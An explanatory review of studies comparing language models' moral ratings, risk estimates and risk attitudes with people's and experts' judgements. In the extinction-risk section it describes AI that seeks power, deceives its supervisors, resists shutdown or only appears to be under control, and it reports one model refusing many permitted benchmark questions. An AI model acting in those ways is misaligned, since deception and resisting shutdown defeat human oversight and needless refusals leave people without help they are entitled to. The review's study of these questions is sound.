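A high score on one set of items may not carry over to another. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 of the 2023 scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Four models and 374 people in the United States then rated them. The correlations between models and people ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on the original versions and from 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

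People rated a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners at 2.6 on the scale from −4 to 4, and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning.

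In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the altered scenarios made little sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People rated these scenarios as more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them, which makes the average rating a less stable target. On 72 altered scenarios that Dillion and colleagues wrote, which people found clearer, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.95. Newer models can't explain all of this improvement, because versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were tested in both studies. The choice of scenarios must account for much of it. But the reply doesn't explain every failure, because the scenario about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners isn't confusing.

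### Majorities and minorities

All of these comparisons use people's average ratings, which hide how much people differ. Suppose the council asks its residents a series of yes-or-no questions, and they split 60/40 on every one. A model that always gives the majority answer would match 100% of the majority answers but only 60% of the individual answers.

The model still agrees with a randomly chosen resident 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen residents agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree among themselves simply because it always gives the majority answer.

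To detect a missing minority, researchers compare the whole distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's. The total variation distance is the simplest way:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of people who give answer i, and q_i is the model's share. With the residents at 60% and 40% and the model at 100% and 0%, the distance is 0.4, so 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' split. On a rating scale, this measure ignores how far apart the answers are. If every resident rates the flood at 9, a model that always answers 8 and one that always answers 1 both get the worst possible distance, 1. The earth mover's distance also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move, so the model that answers 8 gets a distance of 1 and the model that answers 1 gets a distance of 8. A third option, the Jensen-Shannon distance,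 uses information theory to measure how far each distribution is from the average of the two.

The trolley problem, in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by sacrificing one, shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* draws on an earlier survey that gave bilingual students three options. About 27% chose to push a man into the trolley's path, 34% to flip a switch and 39% to do nothing. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both flipped the switch. This was not the students' most common answer, and the total variation distance between the students and either model is 0.66. But two students chosen at random would also agree only about 34% of the time, so each model agrees with individual students about as often as they agree with each other. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that models choosing between kidney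 patients also show little of people's indecision.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution. Dillion and colleagues asked models to rate the morality of the same scenario 500 times and treated the answers as if they came from a crowd. They also asked models directly how people's answers would be distributed, and these estimates were generally closer to the real distributions. The repeated answers show how much a model's own judgement varies, while the direct question draws on what it has learned about people's disagreements. A model may therefore be able to report that 40% of people disagree and still give the majority answer every time.

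### People compared with people

A correlation of 0.95 or an error of one point is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Dillion and colleagues measured this in their 2026 study by randomly splitting their human sample in half 1,000 times and comparing the two halves' average ratings for each scenario. On average, the halves differed by 0.23 points per scenario. A model that differed from the human averages by that amount would agree with people about as well as one half of the sample agreed with the other.

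The models were further away. Their root mean squared error, a rough guide to the typical error that gives extra weight to large ones, was about 0.75 points for Qwen-3-32B and 1 point for GPT-5. These errors are modest on a nine-point scale, but they are several times the difference between the human halves.

The 0.23-point difference was statistically significant in all 1,000 splits, even though both halves came from the same population. A significant difference therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is misaligned with people. For the same reason, the size of the gaps in Grizzard's 52 situations matters more than their number.

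The yardstick also has to suit the comparison. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* measures agreement between individuals who judged how self-driving cars should behave. Each participant saw only 24 of the 30 scenarios, so Cohen's kappa did not suit the design, and the study used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

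D_o is the disagreement observed between participants, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.29, far below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement.

Averages can be highly stable even when individuals agree this little. If we treat 0.29 as the reliability of a single rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

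For 100 people, this comes to about 0.98. A typical individual's ratings would correlate with the crowd's true average at only about √0.29, or 0.54. A model that reached 0.95 on such a task would predict the average much better than most people could, and its ratings would be much closer to the average than most people's are. Calling it "as good as a human" or saying that it judges as an ordinary person does would therefore be misleading. A fair report would give the model's correlation with the average, one person's correlation with the average of the others, and the agreement between two independent groups.

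Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence, and found that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios. A single human answer is a poor target for these tests when people disagree with each other.

### Short lists and significance tests

Five risks are too few for a useful significance test. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and at the usual 5% threshold, in a test that allows for positive or negative correlation, only an identical or exactly reversed order counts as significant. A rho of 0.9, which results from exchanging two neighbouring risks, is not significant. A paper would report the swapped ratings, with a rho of 0.6, as showing "no significant correlation", although the residents and the model agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

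Many lists of principles for responsible AI have about a dozen items, which is too few to measure agreement precisely. A Pearson correlation of 0.5 over 12 items has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, which is compatible with both no agreement and strong agreement. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study with 12 items will find a significant result only about 40% of the time, and it would need about 29 items to raise that to 80%. A researcher who finds no significant correlation over a dozen items should report the interval rather than conclude that the model and people disagree.

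With only 30 items, a non-significant correlation can easily be mistaken for no agreement, as the dispute over altered scenarios shows. In Schröder and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini's ratings of the altered scenarios correlated with people's at 0.53, which was not significant after correction for the large number of correlations they tested. As a single test it would have been significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.75. Agreement was therefore probably not zero, though it was much weaker than on the original scenarios.

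The reply by Dillion and colleagues has the same difficulty. They found that models' average error on Schröder and colleagues' scenarios was 1.08 points larger for the altered versions than for the originals. After they allowed for how confusing people found the scenarios and how much people disagreed, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. But its 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the full original difference. We therefore can't tell from the 30 pairs of scenarios how much of the models' extra error came from confusing material.

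## How likely and how severe: model estimates against expert estimates

Researchers have recently asked language models and specialists the same questions about the risk of human extinction, a business partner's security and the cost of ransomware. The models' answers were close to the specialists' on some measures and far from them on others. We can't tell from these comparisons who was closer to the truth, because none had outcomes to check the answers against.

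### The chance that AI ends humanity

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the same question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access, and Kauk averaged the five answers.

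| | AI researchers (2023) | Models at default settings (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' median risk estimate is twice the researchers' median, but their mean estimate is over a third lower than the researchers' mean. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or lower, but about one in twenty answered 70% or higher, and those high answers pull up the mean. The models' estimates include no such group of high answers, so their mean and median are almost the same.

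The difference in spread is harder to dispute, although averaging five runs explains a little of it. Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five, which suggests that single answers have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the averages. Even 5.8 is only about a quarter of the researchers' 23.

Two other features of the design make the comparison less exact than the identical wording suggests. The researchers answered three years before the models did. The models also had to name the most likely cause in the same reply, so Kauk added descriptions of four possible causes of disaster to the survey question, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare. Reading these could have shifted the models' estimates.

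Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones do. The standard deviation of estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026, the median release date, and 3.4 points among those released since. The newer models' estimates were not significantly higher or lower than those of older models, but the upper ends of their 90% ranges were higher.

A model's price made more difference to its estimate than its age. In Kauk's analysis, a typical model's estimate is 7.0% when a million tokens (fragments of text) of input cost $0.03, and 13.2% when they cost $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so capability may explain the difference, but price is only a rough measure of it. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, though maximum reasoning effort raised the upper end of the range by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium effort.

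### Why 241 answers are not 241 opinions

Kauk doesn't think the 241 models each arrived at about 10% independently, which would have been a good reason to take the number seriously. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. The survey question and its published results may have been in their training data, and the companies' alignment choices also affect what a model will say about AI. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment.

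Estimates quoted in the press would lead to a similar figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome, including 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The list also includes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Models trained on these figures give estimates near the low end of the most quoted range rather than at either extreme.

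A standard formula shows how much shared sources can matter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then n models carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between the models' errors is r = 0.5, the 241 models are about as informative as two independent advisers, and even at r = 0.1 they are less informative than ten. Nobody can calculate r for this question, because that would require knowing the true risk. The researchers aren't independent of each other either, since they read the same papers and talk at the same conferences, but their answers do show where they disagree. Kauk points out that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that people don't have.

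Kauk also considers whether capable models have information about their own abilities and behaviour. Earlier research found that models can to some degree predict which questions they will get right, and can describe habits they acquired in training. If models are gaining more of this information, the best models' estimates might be based partly on what these systems can do. That would fit the higher estimates from expensive models, and the closer agreement and wider ranges of newer ones. But newer models may also agree because they share more training data or similar alignment methods, so the pattern doesn't favour the first explanation. One way to test it would be to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still gives a similar number.

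### How the question shapes the list of causes

Kauk offered the models four possible causes: malicious use, competitive pressure between companies or states, failures inside organisations, and loss of control over the AI. The models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in 0% after rounding.

A test from two months earlier appears to show the reverse. In September 2026 Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok how AI might drive humanity extinct, and to rank the scenarios by likelihood. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* ("AI answers how to destroy humanity, killer robots ranked last", 2026), all four described misuse by people as more pressing than AI attacking people, and gave biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage of critical infrastructure as examples.

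Different definitions of the AI threat largely explain the contradiction. The chatbots in the Business Insider test compared misuse with machines that decide to wipe out humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, and rated that scenario the least likely of all. Kauk's "rogue AI" option instead covers systems that pursue flawed goals to extremes, seek power, or appear to be under control when they aren't. When the chatbots discussed that kind of danger, they treated it as serious. Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely AI catastrophe, Grok described AI that deceives its supervisors and resists shutdown, and Claude described how people might gradually lose control as they came to depend on complex systems. "More pressing" is also a different standard from "most likely to end the species", since a misuse attack could come sooner and still leave most people alive.

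Kauk's wording, by contrast, favors loss of control as an answer. The permanent disempowerment of humanity nearly describes losing control of AI, so a model that chooses loss of control is partly repeating the question. An attack with an engineered virus would have to be extraordinarily deadly to qualify. The 272 specialists in Saeri and colleagues' panel were choosing their top concerns rather than causes of extinction, and they picked weapons and cyberattacks most often.

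Ordinary conversations with chatbots vary in the same way. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, the science writer Julian Cribb (2026) describes asking ChatGPT how AI could make humans extinct. Its answer listed losing control of a superintelligent AI first and biological threats second. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg asked Gemini how AI would kill everyone. Its list began with a system pursuing the wrong goal, followed by loss of control. Each list is a single answer, and neither was presented as a ranking by probability.

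The size of the estimate can also differ between studies. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) put the risk at 26% to 50%, far above the middle 90% of estimates in Kauk's study. The poll is weak evidence because it covers only five models and records their answers in broad bands, but it is a reason not to treat 10% as the settled view of AI systems until someone has systematically varied the wording. Kauk used one English prompt and also recommends testing different wordings.

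### Rating a business partner's security

Companies routinely assess much smaller risks than extinction, such as whether a supplier looks after its data properly. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 people and five models to act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company and assess a fictional partner. They based their assessments on the partner's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices. As is typical in real assessments, the answers were mostly reassuring but showed some weaknesses. The people and the models gave each answer a risk rating from 0 (low) to 10 (high), and each model did this five times.

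| | Average rating | Correlation with people's averages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five models | 1.94 | 0.81 |
| All 50 people | 3.60 | |

The models put the 18 answers in roughly the same order of risk as people did, but rated them 1.66 points lower on average. Because of this gap, Lin's concordance coefficient is only about 0.22 when calculated from the published averages. The correlation between the five-model average and people's ratings is 0.81, but it falls to about 0.66 without one answer, in which the partner admitted that it had inventoried only about 85% of its software and updated the list by hand. People and models both gave this answer their highest rating.

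The gap would change what a company does. If it asked the partner for improvements wherever the risk was rated 3 or higher, people's average ratings would lead to requests on 17 of the 18 controls, while the models' would lead to requests on three.

The gap varies, so adding 1.66 to every model rating would not correct it. It was about 2.5 points for the partner's hardware inventory, which covered 98% of its equipment, and only 0.3 for its yearly security training. Pinto and colleagues suggest that models may understand external threats, such as those from suppliers, better than internal ones. The gap on supplier management was fairly small, at about 0.9, which fits this suggestion, but the smallest gap was on staff training, which is internal.

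The scale may explain part of the difference. People disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, and ratings cannot go below 0. If nine people rate a safe practice at 1 and the tenth rates it at 8, the average is 1.7. Disagreement therefore tends to raise the human average on low-risk items, while a model that gives nearly the same answer in all five runs can stay close to 0. The models' ratings were also well within the range of individual participants' ratings.

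Pinto and colleagues describe their participants as human experts, but only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Most of the others worked in areas such as infrastructure, software and data. The 32 participants at senior or expert level gave higher ratings than the other 18 (3.87 against 3.12), and the models' ratings were further from those of the more experienced group. ChatGPT 5's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the less senior group, although the paper's discussion describes the gap as significant for every model.

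Pinto and colleagues conclude from the models' lower ratings that the models systematically underestimate cybersecurity risk. Showing an underestimate would require knowing how risky such partners turn out to be, for instance how many with an 85% software inventory suffered a breach within two years. The partner in this study is imaginary, so it has no breach record. Experienced staff may rate risk higher because they have seen more go wrong, or because a security manager is more likely to be blamed for a missed danger than for an unnecessary warning. The results fit either explanation.

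### Simulated experts in a ransomware model

A risk estimate often combines several smaller ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They broke the probability of success down further. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network and then moving around inside it, and each step has its own probability given success in the one before:

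P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The researchers wanted to find out how these values would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. They measured ability with hacking tasks from two benchmarks. Each estimator was told that an AI system could solve a certain task, and then judged, for example, how many more attackers there would be as a result.

This takes a lot of expert time, as one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the same values while playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Claude then produced the estimates for all nine scenarios in these roles, and one human expert checked them for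 implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and within 15% in every case. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts' own estimates also varied far more for quantities, and Murray and colleagues observe that the model resembles the more conservative experts.

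The closeness on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the human and simulated experts started from the same baseline, an estimate of each value without AI. Suppose the baseline for one step is 60%, the human experts raise it to 70% and the model raises it to 66%. The model's figure is only 6% below theirs, but its estimate of AI's effect, which is what the researchers wanted to know, is 40% smaller.

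Small errors can produce a large one when an analyst multiplies several estimates together. Suppose the flood town's hydrologists calculate the expected yearly damage from five factors: the chance of extreme rain, the chance that it overtops the river bank, the chance that the existing defences fail, the number of buildings hit and the cost per building. The correct answer is £400,000, which is 1% of £40 million. If a model puts each factor 6% too low, its total is about £294,000 (0.94⁵ × £400,000), which is 27% too low. A flood wall costing £350,000 a year would be worth building on the hydrologists' figure but not on the model's.

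This case is hypothetical, because the 6% that Murray and colleagues report is an average distance, not a shortfall on every factor. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so five independent errors of about 6% would typically put the total off by around 13%. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they compound, and the model's estimates of quantities did tend to be low. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 54% too low, the total would be ten times too small. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

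The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Five descriptions given to one model are not five people, so this is no surprise, but a narrow range has consequences of its own. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answers. Its peak is the expert's best guess, m. Software chose its end points, a and b, to match the range the expert gave and the expert's confidence in that range. The distribution has this mean:

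mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose a human expert thinks an attack will most likely cost £2 million, and the fitted distribution runs from £1 million to £21 million, with a mean of £5 million. A simulated expert gives the same best guess but a much narrower range, so its distribution runs from £1 million to £3 million, with a mean of £2 million. Its expected damage is less than half the human expert's only because its range leaves out rare, very costly attacks.

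In the full set of scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that access to the AI of 2025 would *reduce* the expected damage from espionage by the most capable states and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the small-business scenario, the human experts' distributions developed longer tails as the imagined AI became more capable, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

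### When outcomes can settle the matter

To test accuracy, someone has to collect many forecasts and wait for the results. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, so a model can match the experts and still score badly, or score better than they do by disagreeing.

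Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to test. Suppose that a river floods in 5% of months, that the hydrologists always forecast 5%, and that the model always forecasts 10%. The model's forecast is twice the true risk, but its expected score is only slightly worse, at 0.0500 against 0.0475 for the hydrologists. Even if each month were independent of the last, it would take about 300 months, or 25 years, before the expected difference was twice its standard error. The risks that a council worries about are often much rarer than a 5% chance of flooding each month.

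Forecasting tests therefore rely on large sets of questions about events that resolve within weeks or months. Murray and colleagues justify their simulated experts partly by citing a 2024 study of this kind by Halawi and colleagues, which they read as showing that models can give reasonable estimates, though not fully accurate or superhuman ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence of how today's models compare with expert forecasters. Skill at forecasting elections or prices also may not carry over to estimating the damage from attacks that nobody has yet seen.

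The extinction question can't be scored. It has no deadline, so it can never be resolved as "no", and if the answer turned out to be "yes", there might be nobody left to score it. Model estimates can therefore only be compared with expert estimates, and the value of that comparison depends on how the experts formed their views. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, so a model that agrees with them is probably close to the facts. AI researchers have had no such feedback about extinction. AI researchers also aren't the only reference group. Kauk cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists differed roughly tenfold on this kind of risk, so no model could agree with both.

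A match with experts can show that the model has absorbed their opinions, which is useful to someone who wants to know what specialists think but can't assemble a panel. The evidence is stronger when the model could not have read the answers beforehand, because matching a survey published years ago may be little more than recall. To match unpublished estimates on a newly written question, the model has to reproduce some of the experts' reasoning, unless the model and the experts both simply stayed close to the same starting figure.

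Some errors in risk estimates can be detected without knowing the outcome. In the ransomware study, the prompt stated that the imagined AI could solve the named task and every easier one, so estimated risk should never fall as the tasks get harder. The human experts' total risk rose steadily with difficulty. The simulated experts' total rose and fell, and for some factors they estimated a smaller effect from AI that could solve a harder task. In partial defence of the model, Murray and colleagues suggest that it may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than their own ranking did. The human experts also saw all the tasks at once, which makes it easier to give estimates that rise consistently. They made mistakes too, with one giving a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another giving the same answer for every task.

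## How much risk models accept once they have judged it

Two residents of the flood town could agree on the size of the risk and still vote differently on the meadow scheme because their risk attitudes differed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and who both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One takes the chance and the other settles for the mediocre restaurant.

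### What a gamble is worth

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of £0 or £100 has an expected value of £50. A person's certainty equivalent for the gamble is the sure amount they would find equally attractive. It is £50 for a risk-neutral person, less for a risk-averse person and more for a risk-seeking person.

Economists often describe the whole range of attitudes with one number, g, using a formula called constant relative risk aversion. It gives the utility of receiving an amount x:

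u(x) = x^(1−g) / (1−g)

A g of 0 means risk neutrality, a positive g means risk aversion, and a negative g means risk seeking. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of x.) If g is 0.5, the utility of x is 2√x, so the gamble offers an even chance of a utility of 0 or 20, which averages 10. A sure £25 also has a utility of 10, so the gamble is worth £25, half its expected value. With a g of 0.2 it would be worth about £42, and with 0.8 only about £3. "Constant relative" means that, for a given g, the gamble is worth the same fraction of the prize whatever the prize's size. With a g of 0.5 and a prize of £100 million, it is still worth a quarter of the prize.

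### Separating perceived danger from the decision

A model may act cautiously because it rates the danger higher than others do or because it accepts less risk. To distinguish these explanations, Sun, Min and colleagues had six models and 100 people both rate the danger of a situation from 0 to 100 and act on it (*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, 2026). The three tasks were steering a drone past walls in a hidden wind, choosing one of five triage levels for a simulated patient whose vital signs kept changing, and dividing money among three investments after seeing their price histories. Each model completed 100 trials per task.

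The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). In the drone task, for example, caution meant using more moves to correct for the wind and fewer to head for the goal. They then fitted an ordered logistic regression for each model in each task:

ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k − βx

Y is the category of the decision, x is the danger rating divided by 100, and each θ marks a boundary between categories. The slope β shows how strongly decisions depend on the rating. If β is −6 and θ_2 is −3, the model has a 23% chance of choosing one of the two most cautious categories at a danger rating of 30 and a 77% chance at 70. A more aggressive model has lower boundaries, so it is less likely to act cautiously at the same rating. Averaging the expected category over the range of ratings gives an attitude score between 1 and 5.

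Most models were consistent within a task. When Sun and colleagues repeated the same situations 30 times with the model's memory cleared, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same category for similar danger ratings 99.7% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. It helps to measure ratings and decisions separately, because only one of them may be inconsistent. For example, Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for identical drone flights varied by about half their average, but its decisions at any given rating were completely consistent.

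The attitude scores put the models in this order, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6):

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks (Kendall's W = 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.017), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, W is about 0.62 (p about 0.10). This understates the agreement between triage and investment, which rank all six models in the same order. That would happen by chance only once in 720 times, so something does carry over between those two tasks.

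The pattern may not reflect an attitude to risk, though, because the danger ratings have no common unit. If one model habitually rates a moderate danger at 70 and another rates it at 50, the first will look more aggressive even when both make the same decision, because it acted at a higher rating. A rating habit could carry over between tasks just as an attitude could. In the drone task, the models also gave their ratings after the flight, so the ratings could not have guided the moves, and a collision may have raised them. Six models and three tasks are too few to establish that models have "stable risk personalities", as the researchers put it, especially when one of the six went from most cautious to most aggressive.

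The company that made a model doesn't predict its attitude to risk either. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that in a gambling task, GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking. GPT and Claude are in the opposite order in the table.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Part of this difference is due to sample size, since six people drawn at random from a bell curve would, on average, span only about half the range of 100 people. The researchers attribute the narrow band to training that averages over many people's feedback, but they did not compare models before and after such training. Their follow-up made that comparison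 and found significant differences, according to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026). In the same article, Jing Du, whose group did both studies, says that models varied about as much as people did, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow band.

### Newer models and expected value

Gambles with stated odds avoid the problem of uneven danger ratings, because every model faces the same probabilities. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. Because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model that takes a sure 10 over the gamble has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1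 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The newer models also answered more consistently. Rewording the question or reordering the options barely changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models' consistency and risk neutrality have the same cause. A model that calculates expected values and picks the option with the highest one will give the same answer whatever the wording of the question, so its consistency needn't reflect a temperament. The researchers compared the written reasoning of older and newer models from seven families. Most of the older models also calculated the expected value, usually correctly, but they more often chose against it because of the circumstances. Among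 answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the circumstances rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produces a model's choice, but the choices changed in the same direction.

When the prizes were in dollars, all four frontier models in that test became more cautious as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to giving up 24%. At the top of the scale, Sonnet 5 would therefore take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Its g in the formula rises from about 0.7 to about 1.9, so no single g describes it. A trial with small sums would understate how cautious it would be with a large budget.

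When the tokens had no stated use, five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell from 9.10 to 7.98, and Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 whether it chose for itself, a person or another AI.

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing between crop varieties. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of those six, a teachers' pension fund could take a guaranteed annual return or an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% in one run. It wrote that the gamble had the higher average, but that a pension fund has to meet fixed promises and retired teachers could not recover from a shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this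 scenario, but in none of the others.

Opus 5.5, the next Opus model, moved further from neutrality by refusing to answer, which is of little use to anyone seeking advice. It refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did, so the refusals seem to depend more on wording than on risk.

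### Models that predict people's gambles

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* They took the lottery choices of 1,307 people from surveys in four cities. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer nine or ten lottery questions as that person. They then estimated g from the real and the simulated choices.

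| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The differences are large. One of the Sydney lotteries paid either 0.5 or 20 with equal probability, an expected value of 10.25. It is worth a guaranteed 7.3 at the real respondents' average g, 5.6 at o1-mini's and only 1.7 at GPT-4o's.

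Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk-averse than people, although their table shows that o1-mini made the Hong Kong respondents less risk-averse than they really were. Giving the instructions in Chinese took both models further from the real answers in Hong Kong and Nanjing. GPT-4o's g for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, while the real respondents' g was 0.130. The simulated attitudes had a similar, bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the real distributions varied in shape and sometimes came close to having two peaks.

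### Why the results differ

The models belong to different generations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Mikaelson and colleagues also found OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models risk-averse. But the kind of training seems to matter more than the date. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect expected-value maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, although the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. This fits the results of Song and colleagues, in which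 o1-mini, a reasoning model, was less risk-averse than GPT-4o in every city, though the gap in Dhaka was not statistically significant.

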